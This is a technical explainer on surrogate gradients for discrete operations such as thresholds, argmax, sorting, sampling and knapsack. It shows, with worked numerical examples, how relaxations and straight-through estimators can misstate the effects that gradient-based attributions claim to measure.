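# Surrogate gradients for discrete operations and how faithfully they explain the original computation

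## Why discrete steps give no useful gradient, and what an attribution claims

A surrogate gradient is a derivative that a programmer substitutes for one that is zero or does not exist. Programmers need one when they want to differentiate a computation that contains a discrete operation, a step whose output jumps between separate values, such as a threshold that returns 0 or 1, rounding to the nearest whole number, a table lookup, a ranking, or a random draw from a list. Neural networks and ordinary numerical programs contain many such steps. Researchers first wanted surrogate gradients to train networks that contain them. People now also use surrogate gradients to explain programs, by computing how strongly an output depends on each input or internal part and treating the results as an account of what the program did. A derivative that is good enough for training may not be accurate enough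 for explanation.

### Derivatives, forward and backward

The derivative of a function at a point is how much the output changes per unit change in the input, for very small changes. If y = u² and u is 6, the derivative is 12, so raising u by 0.01 raises y by about 0.12. The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives with respect to each input.

The chain rule covers steps that feed into one another. Suppose u is itself 3x, with x = 2. A small change in x makes a change three times as large in u, which makes a change twelve times larger again in y, so the derivative of y with respect to x is 3 × 12 = 36. Along a chain, derivatives multiply. (Where several chains run from the same input to the output, their products add up.)

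Software does this bookkeeping by automatic differentiation. *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes two stages. In the forward pass, the program computes the output from the input while the library records every operation in a graph. In the backward pass, the library follows that graph from the output back to the inputs and multiplies the derivatives together. One backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input and every internal value. Nudging each of N quantities separately and rerunning the program would take about N times as much computation (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*). Gradients are appealing as explanations mostly because they avoid this extra computation.

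PyTorch builds a new graph on each run, and the graph contains only operations that ran. If a program tests whether x exceeds 5 and then takes one of two branches, the graph contains the branch taken but not the test.

### Where the chain breaks

The simplest threshold function returns 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Changing the input from 2 to 2.01 leaves the output at 1, so the derivative there is zero, as it is at every input except 0. At 0 the output jumps, so the function has no finite derivative. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, comparisons, indexing, sorting and top-k selection among the operations with the same problem.

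In the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.round() gradient*, a user asked what the library does in the backward pass, and the answer was a few lines of code that round 1.5 and get a gradient of 0. Rounding jumps from 1 to 2 at exactly 1.5, so it has no derivative there. PyTorch has a list of rules for such points, one of which extends the gradient by continuity from neighbouring points. The slope is zero on both sides of 1.5, so this rule gives 0.

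The tutorial *Why Autograd Needs Floats, Not Ints* explains that one step with a zero derivative makes the gradient zero for everything before it, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives together. For example, suppose a function doubles x, rounds the result, subtracts 5 and squares. At x = 1.5, the output is (3 − 5)² = 4. The chain rule gives −4 for the squaring, 0 for the rounding and 2 for the doubling, so their product is 0, even though increasing x to 2 lowers the output from 4 to 1.

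Argmax, which returns the position of the largest entry in a list, fails in a slightly different way. In the list (0.1, 0.4, 0.8), the third entry is the largest. Raising the second entry to 0.5 or 0.7 doesn't change the result, but raising it to 0.9 changes the winning position from third to second. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) notes that the derivative is 0 everywhere except at the boundary between states, where it is undefined. If the program stores the position as an integer, the software may not return even a zero, since JAX, another library for automatic differentiation, by default differentiates only with respect to floating-point or complex numbers. The derivative with respect to the chosen entry's value is still available. If the program goes on to use the winning 0.8, a small change in that value passes through with derivative 1, but the gradient doesn't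 reflect how the entry was selected.

A random draw is not a function of its inputs, since the same probabilities can give different results. PyTorch's documented rule is to mark such operations as non-differentiable, so that a backward pass through them stops with an error. For someone producing an attribution, an error is better than a zero gradient, because a zero can be mistaken for a finding.

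The zeros above correctly measure how the output responds to a vanishingly small change, but they are useless to anyone who wants to know what happens when the discrete step produces a different result.

### Training with a substitute, and explaining with one

The oldest way around the problem dates from the 1950s. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a single-layer network with a binary output, whose learning rule in effect treats the threshold as the identity function, with derivative 1. Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to multilayer networks in a 2012 video lecture and, according to *AdaSTE* (2022), credited it to Alex Krizhevsky. Bengio and colleagues named it the straight-through estimator in 2013. To their surprise, it gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, of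 the methods they compared on a small handwritten-digit task. In November 2016, two groups independently published a smooth approximation of random draws from a list. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, called it Gumbel-Softmax, and Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution.

All of these authors wanted gradients for training, where a gradient only has to give a direction for adjusting the parameters so that the loss (the measure of error) tends to fall. The learner takes a small step, computes a new gradient and steps again. A gradient ten times too large does no harm if the step size is ten times smaller. Paulus and colleagues call a gradient informative when it provides "a stable local direction leading to improvements in the objective", which is a sensible criterion for optimization but implies nothing about the size of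 any effect.

Yin and colleagues state that the straight-through "gradient" is not the gradient of the loss, and in general is not the gradient of any function, because the forward and backward passes do not match. But they prove that it can still train a network. For a two-layer network with binary activations and normally distributed inputs, stepping against the average straight-through gradient lowers the expected loss, provided the substitute derivative is suitable. The identity, which the perceptron uses, can fail near certain local minima.

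People read an attribution once, so no later step can correct its errors, as can happen in training. They compare the numbers and conclude that one part mattered twice as much as another, or that a third pushed the output down. Those conclusions depend entirely on the sizes and signs of the numbers.

### Three formulas

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as the problem of decomposing a single prediction into contributions from each feature of the input. The result is a list of scores, one per feature, and the same idea carries over to internal parts of a network. Write f for the function, x for the input and xᵢ for its i-th entry. The plain gradient takes the derivative itself as the score:

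scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Some authors take its absolute value and so drop the sign. Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the size of the input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients compares x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is under study (often all zeros). It averages the derivative along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

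scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The method does the extra computation so that the scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the change being explained. This property is called completeness.

The product f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) shows how the methods differ. Both derivatives equal 1, so the plain gradient and input times gradient each give (1, 1), which sums to 2 although the output is 1. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives (½, ½). Sarpong and Commey use this function to show that moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the attribution to (0, 1), even though the function and the prediction stay the same. Neither answer is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

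Completeness requires f to be differentiable along the line from the baseline to the input. Isolated kinks don't break it, but jumps do. Suppose f is a threshold that switches from 0 to 1 when x passes 0.5, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output changes by 1, but the derivative is zero at every point on the line except 0.5. The integral is therefore zero, and so is the score of the feature that caused the entire change. Averaging over more points along the path or multiplying by the input doesn't fix this.

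### Faithfulness as a prediction about interventions

To call such a score wrong, one needs something to hold it against. The usual informal standard, that an explanation should reflect the model's actual reasoning, is too loose to check. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a condition they call agreement, which is easy to check. Choose an intervention, such as masking a word or altering an internal value. From the attribution scores alone, without running the altered computation, work out how much the output should change. Then make the alteration, run the forward pass again and record how much the output did change. The attribution satisfies agreement if, for every intervention in a family stated in advance,

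|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance, also stated in advance. An attribution is therefore never faithful in general, only with respect to certain interventions and to a certain accuracy.

The full definition from Madsen and colleagues also requires validity, which means that the model must have met the altered states in training or been prepared for them by its training. A language model that never saw a blanked-out word may respond to one in ways that reveal little about the word. Madsen and colleagues built a model to meet these conditions, so methods applied to ordinary models after training predictably do poorly by the same standard. But it is fair to require agreement of any method, and validity is often the easier condition to meet for discrete steps, because a switch that is sometimes on and sometimes off in normal use has, by itself, no unfamiliar setting.

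Madsen and colleagues also explain that gradients can fail because they measure sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing something or changing it substantially. A gradient predicts that effect only if the function is close to linear over the whole change. A smooth network may be close enough to linear, and if it isn't, one can make the change smaller until it is. Shrinking the change doesn't help with a discrete step, because its smallest possible change is a full jump.

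One can measure the effect of each part by switching the parts off one at a time and recording what changes. The record is correct by construction for those single changes, and with a handful of parts this is the method to use. With millions of parts it takes too much computation, so people estimate the effects from a backward pass instead. The agreement condition is then the test of whether those estimates can replace the measured effects.

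### A switch with two settings

An example small enough to work out by hand comes from Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, who used it to show how biased gradient estimates can mislead training. A switch b is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability p = sigmoid(s), where s is an adjustable number and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. The output is

f(b) = (b − 0.45)²

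Let p be 0.2, which puts s at about −1.386. The output is f(0) = 0.2025 with the switch off and f(1) = 0.3025 with it on, so turning the switch on raises the output by 0.10. Because the switch has only two settings, this difference completely describes the effect of the intervention.

A program can run this by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting b to 1 if s + log(u/(1 − u)) is at least 0, which for this s means u is at least 0.8. If u is 0.5, then b is 0 and the output is 0.2025. In the backward pass, the derivative of the square is 2(0 − 0.45) = −0.9 and the derivative of the threshold is 0, so the gradient with respect to s is 0.

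The slope of −0.9 at b = 0 also has the wrong sign. The curve (b − 0.45)² does fall as b rises from 0, but switching b from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.10. At b = 1 the slope is 1.1, which has the right sign but is eleven times too large. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 does return 0.10, but by averaging slopes at settings such as 0.3 and 0.7 that the switch never takes. The formula 0.2025 + 0.10b gives the same outputs at 0 and 1, so it defines the same discrete computation, but its slope is 0.10 everywhere. The derivative at b therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to interpolate between the two settings.

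A surrogate gradient replaces the threshold's zero derivative with another number, so that a signal reaches s. One method smooths the switch, and another keeps the switch but changes the backward pass. A third computes the effect of s on the average output instead of the effect of b on a single run. Each method returns a nonzero number, but that number may not measure the 0.10 increase in output from turning the switch on.

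## Deciding what the gradient should measure

Before choosing a surrogate gradient, we have to decide what it should approximate. People use "the effect of the switch" for at least four different numbers, which don't all have the same sign in the running example. There, the switch b is off, it comes on with probability p = 0.2, p is the sigmoid of the adjustable number s, and the output is (b − 0.45)².

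| Target | Question | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip effect | How much does the output change if the switch changes and everything else stays the same? | +0.10 |
| Fixed-choice derivative | How fast does the output change as s rises, if the switch stays where it is? | 0 |
| Average-output derivative | How fast does the output, averaged over random draws, change as s rises? | +0.016 per unit of s |
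| Soft-program derivative | How fast does the output of a smooth replacement program change as s rises? | −0.08 per unit of s, with b replaced by p |

Each of the four values correctly measures something different. An attribution is wrong when someone computes one of them and interprets it as another.

### Flipping the choice

The flip effect is the +0.10 found earlier by running the program with the switch off and then on. It is the observed change in the agreement condition, and it requires no assumption about what happens between 0 and 1. It is the right target for explaining why a particular run came out as it did, or what would happen without some component.

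A flip effect is a single number only when the choice has two options. A letter of DNA has three possible replacements, each with its own effect, and a word has tens of thousands. The effect also depends on the other switches. Suppose two switches are both on, and the output is 1 when at least one is on and 0 otherwise. Turning off either one alone changes nothing, so both flip effects are 0, but turning off both lowers the output to 0. A report of a flip effect therefore needs to include the replacement and the settings of the other switches.

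### Holding the choice fixed

Max-pooling, a step in many image networks, takes the largest number in each small patch of its input. The output's derivative is 1 with respect to the largest number and 0 with respect to the others. These are true derivatives, not surrogates, and they predict the output correctly as long as the same number remains the largest.

Programs with branches behave the same way. Suppose a courier charges 2 per kilogram for parcels up to 10 kg and 3 per kilogram for heavier ones. A 9.9 kg parcel costs 19.8 and a 10.1 kg parcel costs 30.3, an increase of 10.5. The derivative of the charge with respect to weight at 9.9 kg is 2, which would imply an increase of only 0.4. Weight affects the charge both through the selected value, here the formula 2w, and through the selection, here the test that picked the formula.

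The derivative covers only the path through the selected value, as Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, show by writing an if-else statement as

result = π·v₁ + (1 − π)·v₀

where π is the outcome of the test (1 or 0) and v₁ and v₀ are the results of the two branches. The derivative with respect to v₁ is π and with respect to v₀ is 1 − π, which is correct. But π comes from a threshold, so anything that acts through it gets a derivative of zero.

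In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt an entire computer, the Atari 2600 games console, so that software can differentiate it. Reading from memory passes the gradient to the byte that was fetched, so a gradient can show which stored byte produced a pixel's colour. The gradient for the joystick is zero because the joystick affects the picture through an integer, the screen column of a sprite.

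The fixed-choice derivative is the right target when the selection is taken as given, as when someone asks which stored values went into a result or how the earlier words of a generated text affect the next one. In the running example, this derivative is zero for s. That is correct because s has no further effect once the switch is off, but it would be a mistake to conclude that s doesn't matter.

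### Averaging over a random choice

Other questions concern many runs at once. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) deals with simulations of large populations, such as the people in an epidemic. Researchers usually want to know the expected number of infections rather than whether a particular simulated person falls ill, so the gradient should measure how that expected number changes with, say, the transmission rate.

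In the running example the average output is

(1 − p) × 0.2025 + p × 0.3025 = 0.2025 + 0.10p

so its derivative with respect to p is the flip effect, 0.10. At p = 0.2, p rises by p(1 − p) = 0.16 per unit of s, which gives 0.016. The 0.16 only converts units, but it can reorder a ranking. Another switch with the same flip effect and p = 0.99 would score about sixteen times lower, because s hardly moves a probability that is already close to 1. A nearly certain choice can look unimportant by this measure even if reversing it would change a great deal.

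With several independent switches, the derivative with respect to one switch's probability is its flip effect averaged over the settings of the others. In the earlier example, the output is 1 when at least one of two switches is on. If each switch is on half the time, each derivative is 0.5, even though both flip effects are 0 when both switches are on.

A plain threshold involves no randomness, so it has no average output to differentiate until someone adds noise. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, smooth a program by adding normally distributed noise to its inputs and averaging the output. The derivative of this average depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the threshold is at 0.5 and the input is 0.3. The derivative is 0.54 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 1.21 when it is 0.2, and 0.39 when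 it is 1. If the real input has measurement error of a known size, that error determines the noise level. Otherwise, someone has to choose the level and report it. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) uses the same method for three-valued verdicts on a signal. The verdicts stay discrete, but the noise makes their probabilities vary smoothly with the signal.

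### The missing boundary term

When a program contains a discrete step, averaging the gradients of individual runs can give the wrong derivative for the average output, however many runs one uses. *Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. A program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, then returns 1 if u is below t and 0 otherwise. The average output is t, so its derivative with respect to t is 1. But in each run the output is flat on either side of the threshold, so every run's gradient is 0 and so is their average.

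Suppose t increases from 0.30 to 0.31. The output stays the same in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, where u lies between 0.30 and 0.31, it jumps from 0 to 1, so the average output rises by 0.01, or 1 per unit of t. Halving the step halves the share of runs that jump, but each jump is still a full 1, so the average still rises by 1 per unit of t. The derivative of a single run does not capture this increase because, for almost any u, a small enough step in t leaves that run's output unchanged.

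The correct formula has an extra piece, the boundary term:

derivative of the average = average of the per-run derivatives + (size of the jump) × (rate at which runs cross the boundary)

In the running example, the per-run derivatives are all zero, so the whole gradient comes from the boundary term. The jump is 0.10 and runs cross from off to on at a rate of 0.16 per unit of s, which gives a gradient of 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016.

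Mathematicians describe the derivative of a jump as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. An integral over u includes that area, but a program that evaluates the derivative at sampled values of u will almost never hit the spike. According to Bangaru and colleagues, the error arises because programmers usually replace the average with a sum over samples and then differentiate the sum, when they should differentiate first and sample afterwards. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, notes that a simulated average of a discontinuous function isn't differentiable either, because it is a finite sum of discontinuous functions. With 1,000 runs, the simulated average is a staircase in t with steps 0.001 high, and the slope between steps is zero.

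Object edges in computer graphics have the same structure. A pixel's colour is an average over its area, so it can change when a corner of a triangle moves and the triangle covers more or less of the pixel. But if the triangle has a single colour, a sample point inside it keeps that colour until an edge passes over the point, so the per-sample gradient with respect to the corner is zero. All of the change happens at the edges, so Teg, the programming language that Bangaru and colleagues built, turns the derivative into three integrals, one along each edge.

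Only some branches need this treatment. Michel, Mu and colleagues (2024) write in *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* that the problem arises when a condition involves both a parameter and a variable that the program averages over. If the condition involves only the parameter, as in the courier's price list, the ordinary derivative is correct almost everywhere. In *A𝛿*, a system for differentiating shaders (small graphics programs), the inputs that discontinuous operations depend on are called "Dirac parameters".

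Michel and colleagues show the effect of omitting the boundary terms by fitting a bell curve cut off at two points to a complete one, adjusting its centre and both cut-offs. Standard automatic differentiation, which omits these terms, moved the centre but left the cut-offs at their starting values of −1 and 4 for all 100 steps. With the boundary terms included, the cut-offs reached their best values of −10 and 10, and the final error was more than a thousand times smaller. An attribution based on the standard gradient would have given the cut-offs a score of zero, even though nearly all of the error came from them.

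The same thing can happen whenever someone averages gradients over a dataset. If a lender approves every applicant who scores above some limit, each applicant's decision has a gradient of zero with respect to the limit, so the average gradient over a million applicants is also zero. But moving the limit would still change the approval rate. Averaging the individual gradients leaves out this effect, and there are unbiased ways to estimate the missing term.

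### Smoothing the program

The soft-program derivative comes from a different program, one that accepts values between the discrete ones. Replacing b with p in the running example gives an output of (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625 and a derivative with respect to s of

2 × (0.2 − 0.45) × 0.16 = −0.08

This is five times as large as the average-output derivative and has the opposite sign. The output is also wrong, since the original program never returns 0.0625 and its average is 0.2225.

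The two results differ because the average blends the two outputs, while the soft program blends the two settings of the switch and then squares the result. They agree if everything after the switch is a straight line. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues give the same condition for the straight-through estimator, whose bias is small when the average of f(b) is close to f at the average of b. Here those two numbers are 0.2225 and 0.0625.

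Following the −0.08 would push p up to 0.45, where the average output is 0.2475, although the lowest possible average is 0.2025, at p = 0. Tucker and colleagues saw something similar when they minimised this average with a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which settled on a switch that was still random, while the unbiased methods found the right answer. Lowering the temperature was enough to get an acceptable result in a problem this small.

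Smoothing gives an average if the blending comes last. Blondel and Roulet replace the hard test in an if-else statement with a sigmoid and mix the results of the two branches. The mixture is exactly the average output when the branch is chosen at random with the sigmoid's probability. Smoothing each part of a program separately may not give the average output. For example, suppose a gate returns 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. At x = 0, smoothing the two comparisons with a standard logistic curve and multiplying them gives 0.53, while adding logistic noise to x and averaging the output of the whole gate gives 0.46. Multiplying treats the comparisons as independent, as if separate noise were added to x for each. The gap closes as the smoothing shrinks, but with heavy smoothing it is hard to say what the product measures. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger similarly object that methods that take weighted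 averages of a program's variables across branches produce a smoothed output with no clear interpretation.

### Values the program never takes

The wrong sign in the running example has a simple algebraic source. The output differs by one term from the straight line 0.2025 + 0.10b, which defines the same discrete computation:

(b − 0.45)² = 0.2025 + 0.10b − b(1 − b)

The last term is zero at both settings of the switch. Without it, the soft-program derivative is 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016, which matches the average. Multiplying the term by 10 leaves the discrete program's behavior unchanged but makes the soft-program derivative about −0.94. A suitable multiplier could produce any derivative. No test of the discrete program could show which version to prefer, because the versions differ only at switch values that the discrete program never uses.

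This happens with logical operations as well as squares. Blondel and Roulet list three standard ways to extend the logical operation "and" to numbers between 0 and 1: the product a·b, the smaller of a and b, and a + b − 1 with negative results set to 0. All three give the right answer whenever a and b are 0 or 1. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, their derivatives with respect to a are 0.5, 0 and 1. Whether a appears moderately important, irrelevant or decisive in an attribution would therefore depend on the formula.

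A smooth version also needs more than the right optimum. Le and Ngo (2026), in *AAC*, study how to choose a few landmarks on a map to speed up route-finding. They prove that a relaxation which mixes the landmarks' distances has the same optimal value as the discrete problem, but note that straight-through training may not find it. They also derive exact gradients for a second relaxation, which averages over random sets of landmarks.

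A neural network learns its function from data, so nobody chose how it behaves at intermediate values. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, examined networks that read DNA as four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The four numbers always sum to 1 in the training data, so the network can behave arbitrarily where they don't. But the gradient also includes a component in the direction that changes the sum. In networks trained on synthetic sequences, the gradient pointed more than 60° away from the plane where the numbers sum to 1 at about 5–15% of positions, and more than 30° away at 20–40%. Subtracting the mean of the four derivatives at each position removes this component, and the correction consistently improved the attributions on synthetic data with known answers.

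The correction subtracts the same number from all four derivatives, which leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the gradient's prediction for replacing an A with a C is the same before and after. That prediction still relies on the slope towards mixtures of A and C, which never appeared in the training data. Replacing the letter and running the network again avoids this problem because it uses only real sequences.

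### When a halfway value means something

Intermediate values can be meaningful. A sprite at column 40.5 of a screen can be drawn by dividing its brightness between columns 40 and 41, and the picture looks like a sprite halfway between them. Maier and colleagues recover a gradient for the sprite's position this way. Columns have an order, neighbouring columns give similar pictures, and the column number is a rounded version of a position that could have been continuous. Rounding a temperature to the nearest degree is similar. For steps like these, the soft-program derivative is meaningful because it measures how the output would respond if the program didn't round.

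An opcode, the number that selects which instruction a processor carries out, is only a label, so the instructions with codes 105 and 106 may have nothing in common. The processor also couldn't produce an average of the results of "add" and "jump". Branches inside the console have the same problem. Maier and colleagues smooth a branch by blending the two possible addresses of the next instruction. If those are 20 bytes apart, a half-taken branch points halfway between them, which may be at an unrelated instruction or in the middle of one. The forward pass uses the hard branch, so the program never goes there, but the gradient is the slope of that blend.

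Word identity is closer to the opcode than to the screen column. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, and the lists for "cat" and "seven" can be averaged, but the result does not correspond to any word. The flip effect and the average-output derivative remain well defined for such choices because they use only the real options. The soft-program derivative is at best an estimate of one of them that takes little compute, and its accuracy has to be checked against the discrete program.

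## Replacing the discrete step with a smooth one

A relaxation is a smooth function that replaces a discrete operation and approaches it as a parameter called the temperature falls to zero. Automatic differentiation works normally on the resulting program and returns the soft-program derivative. How close that derivative is to the flip effect or the average-output derivative depends on the relaxation and the temperature.

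In March 2026, Paulus and colleagues released SoftJAX and SoftTorch, two libraries that collect relaxations from many separate projects as replacements for the ordinary functions of JAX and PyTorch. They left out methods that add random noise, which this section covers later.

### Thresholds and branches

Many of the libraries' functions start from a soft threshold:

h = sigmoid(x/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ))

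Here x is the distance above the switching point, τ is the temperature, and the derivative is h(1 − h)/τ. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the input is 0.3, so x is −0.2 and the hard output is 0. At τ = 1, the soft output is 0.45 and the derivative is 0.25. At τ = 0.1, the soft output is 0.12 and the derivative is 1.05. At τ = 0.01, the soft output is almost exactly 0, but the derivative has dropped to 0.0000002. The gradient is sizeable only when the input is within a few τ of the switching point. SoftJAX also has polynomial versions that reach exactly 0 and 1 about 5τ from the switching point, beyond which their derivative is exactly zero.

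The soft threshold can also be used to build smooth versions of other functions, sometimes in more than one way. Integrating the soft threshold gives a smooth version of max(0, x), a common function in neural networks, and so does multiplying the soft threshold by x. At x = −2 and a temperature of 1, the integral has a derivative of +0.12 and the product has a derivative of −0.09. Both approach max(0, x) as the temperature falls, so the hard function is no basis for preferring either sign.

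A soft branch computes both results and blends them. The courier from the previous section charges 2 per kilogram up to 10 kg and 3 per kilogram above that. With h = sigmoid((w − 10)/τ) for a parcel of weight w, the soft charge is

h · 3w + (1 − h) · 2w

and its derivative with respect to w is

(2 + h) + w · h(1 − h)/τ

The first part is a blend of the two rates. The second part is the effect of weight on the selection, which the fixed-choice derivative leaves out. For a 9.9 kg parcel, which really costs 19.8, the results are:

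| Temperature (kg) | Soft charge | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 2.05 |

The derivative rises and then falls as the temperature drops, and the price list gives no basis for preferring one of these values. The error in the scale used to choose between the two rates might provide a basis. If that error is random and about 0.1 kg, then 21.7 is roughly how fast the average charge rises with weight.

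### Choosing one entry from a list

A program can store the result of an argmax as a list of 0s with a single 1 at the winning position. The usual relaxation is softmax, which replaces that list with positive weights that add up to 1:

pⱼ = e^(xⱼ/τ) / (e^(x₁/τ) + … + e^(xₙ/τ))

With its default settings, SoftJAX turns the scores (0.1, 0.4, 0.8) into weights of about (0.004, 0.042, 0.953). A soft table lookup then returns the weighted average of all the entries instead of a single entry. Using these weights to look up the highest score in the same list gives 0.78 instead of 0.8.

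The derivative of a soft lookup with respect to a table entry is that entry's weight. With respect to a score, it is

pⱼ · (Tⱼ − average)/τ

where Tⱼ is the table entry at position j and the average is the blended result. Suppose the three scores select from a table with entries 50, 20 and 10, at a temperature of 0.1. The hard program returns 10. The derivatives with respect to the three scores are 0.36, 1.76 and −2.11. By this measure the second option matters about five times as much as the first, but choosing the first would raise the output by 40 and choosing the second would raise it by only 10. The second scores higher because it came closer to winning. A score gradient multiplies the effect of an option by how near the program was to choosing it, and someone who wants only the effect has to separate the two.

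### Logic

Soft comparisons return numbers between 0 and 1, which SoftJAX treats as probabilities. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, "all of these" becomes the product, and the other logical operations are built from those two. The product is the correct probability if the conditions are independent, but it shrinks quickly as conditions are added. If 20 conditions each have a value of 0.9, they are all true in the hard program, but their product is only 0.12. SoftJAX also offers the geometric mean, which gives 0.9 here and keeps the gradients at a workable size, but is not the probability that all 20 conditions hold.

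Building one operation from others can introduce errors even when the inputs are independent. SoftJAX defines "exactly one of p and q" as "(p and not q) or (not p and q)". At p = q = 0.5 its formulas give 0.4375, but the probability that exactly one of two fair coins lands heads is 0.5. The error arises because the soft "or" treats its two parts as independent, although they can never both be true.

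### Sorting and selecting the top k

Sorting n numbers amounts to multiplying them by a permutation matrix, a grid of 0s and 1s that shows which number goes to which place. Each row and column contains a single 1. A soft sort allows fractions in the grid, so each place in the sorted list receives a blend of several numbers.

One way to compute the fractions is optimal transport, the problem of moving material between two sets of points at the lowest cost. Each input number xᵢ starts with an equal share of the material, and n evenly spaced anchor points yⱼ must each receive one share. Moving material costs the squared distance, so the cheapest plan sends the smallest number's share to the lowest anchor, the next smallest to the next anchor, and so on, which sorts the list. The relaxation chooses the amounts Γᵢⱼ that minimise

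Σ Γᵢⱼ (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + τ Σ Γᵢⱼ (log Γᵢⱼ − 1)

The second term penalises concentrated plans, so material spreads to neighbouring anchors and the plan varies smoothly with the inputs. For top-k selection, k anchors receive one share each and one extra anchor receives the rest.

SoftSort is a faster approximation. It sorts the list with the hard operation, then fills each row of the grid with softmax weights that are larger for numbers closer to the sorted value for that row. In the row for the smallest value of (0.1, 0.4, 0.8), at a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001, so the soft minimum is 0.115.

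A different approach works on the ranks directly. The permutahedron is the shape whose corners are all the possible orderings of 1, 2, …, n, together with everything between them. To get soft ranks, one divides the scores by −τ and finds the nearest point of the permutahedron. With two items this has a simple solution. The rank of the first item is

1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/(2τ), limited to the range from 1 to 2

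where rank 1 is the highest. At a temperature of 1, scores of 3.0 and 2.6 get ranks of 1.3 and 1.7. If the scores differ by more than the temperature, the ranks are exactly 1 and 2 and the gradient is exactly zero. The method takes time proportional to n log n, but it returns only sorted values or ranks, without the grid that shows which input went where.

The choice of soft method also affects speed. Paulus and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass on 4,096 numbers. The fastest soft method took 1.0 milliseconds, about 3.8 times as long as a hard sort. It uses a sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps, with a soft threshold in each step. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds, and optimal transport was among the slowest.

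Random perturbation smooths a discrete step without a specially designed formula. It adds noise to the scores, runs the hard sort or selection, and averages the results over many repetitions. This average varies smoothly with the scores. Every run uses the real operation, so each entry in a soft selection can be read as the share of runs in which that item was selected, but the repeated runs take time.

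Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming*, relax a harder selection problem. In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the program must choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The standard algorithm goes through the items one at a time and keeps a table of the best value for each remaining capacity:

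V[i, c] = max(V[i−1, c], valueᵢ + V[i−1, c − weightᵢ])

The first option skips item i and the second takes it. The relaxation replaces every max with a smooth version. The derivative of the final table entry with respect to an item's value is then that item's soft selection, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the limit is 3 kg. Item A weighs 3 kg and is worth 5, B weighs 2 kg and is worth 3, and C weighs 1 kg and is worth 1.5. The hard answer is A alone, since B and C together are worth only 4.5. With the smooth maximum τ · log(e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ)) and a temperature τ of 0.5, the soft selection is 0.72 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.27 for C. Each number is the probability that the item appears in an allowed set drawn at random, with more valuable sets more likely to be drawn. B and C have nearly equal probabilities because they usually appear together.

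That smooth maximum comes from an entropy penalty, and it never gives an item a selection of exactly 0 or 1. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also study penalties that can give exactly 0 or 1. With those, the soft selection equals the hard one below some positive temperature, so its gradient there is zero. They also prove that, within the family of penalties they consider, only entropy makes the result independent of the order of the items. With the others, reordering the items can change the soft selection and any attribution based on it.

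### Soft sampling

A random draw needs one more step than an argmax, because the program must first separate the randomness from the probabilities. Suppose option k has a positive weight αₖ and should come up with probability αₖ/(α₁ + … + αₙ). Imagine giving each option an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at rate αₖ. The probability density of clock k ringing at time t is αₖe^(−αₖt), and the chance that another clock j is still silent then is e^(−αⱼt). Multiplying these together and integrating over t gives the chance that k rings first:

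αₖ ∫₀^∞ e^(−(α₁ + … + αₙ)t) dt = αₖ/(α₁ + … + αₙ)

This is exactly the required probability, so choosing the first clock to ring is a correct way to make the draw.

A program can compute the ringing time as −log(Uₖ)/αₖ, where Uₖ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Taking the negative logarithm of each time reverses their order, so the first clock to ring is the option with the largest value of

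log αₖ + Gₖ, where Gₖ = −log(−log Uₖ)

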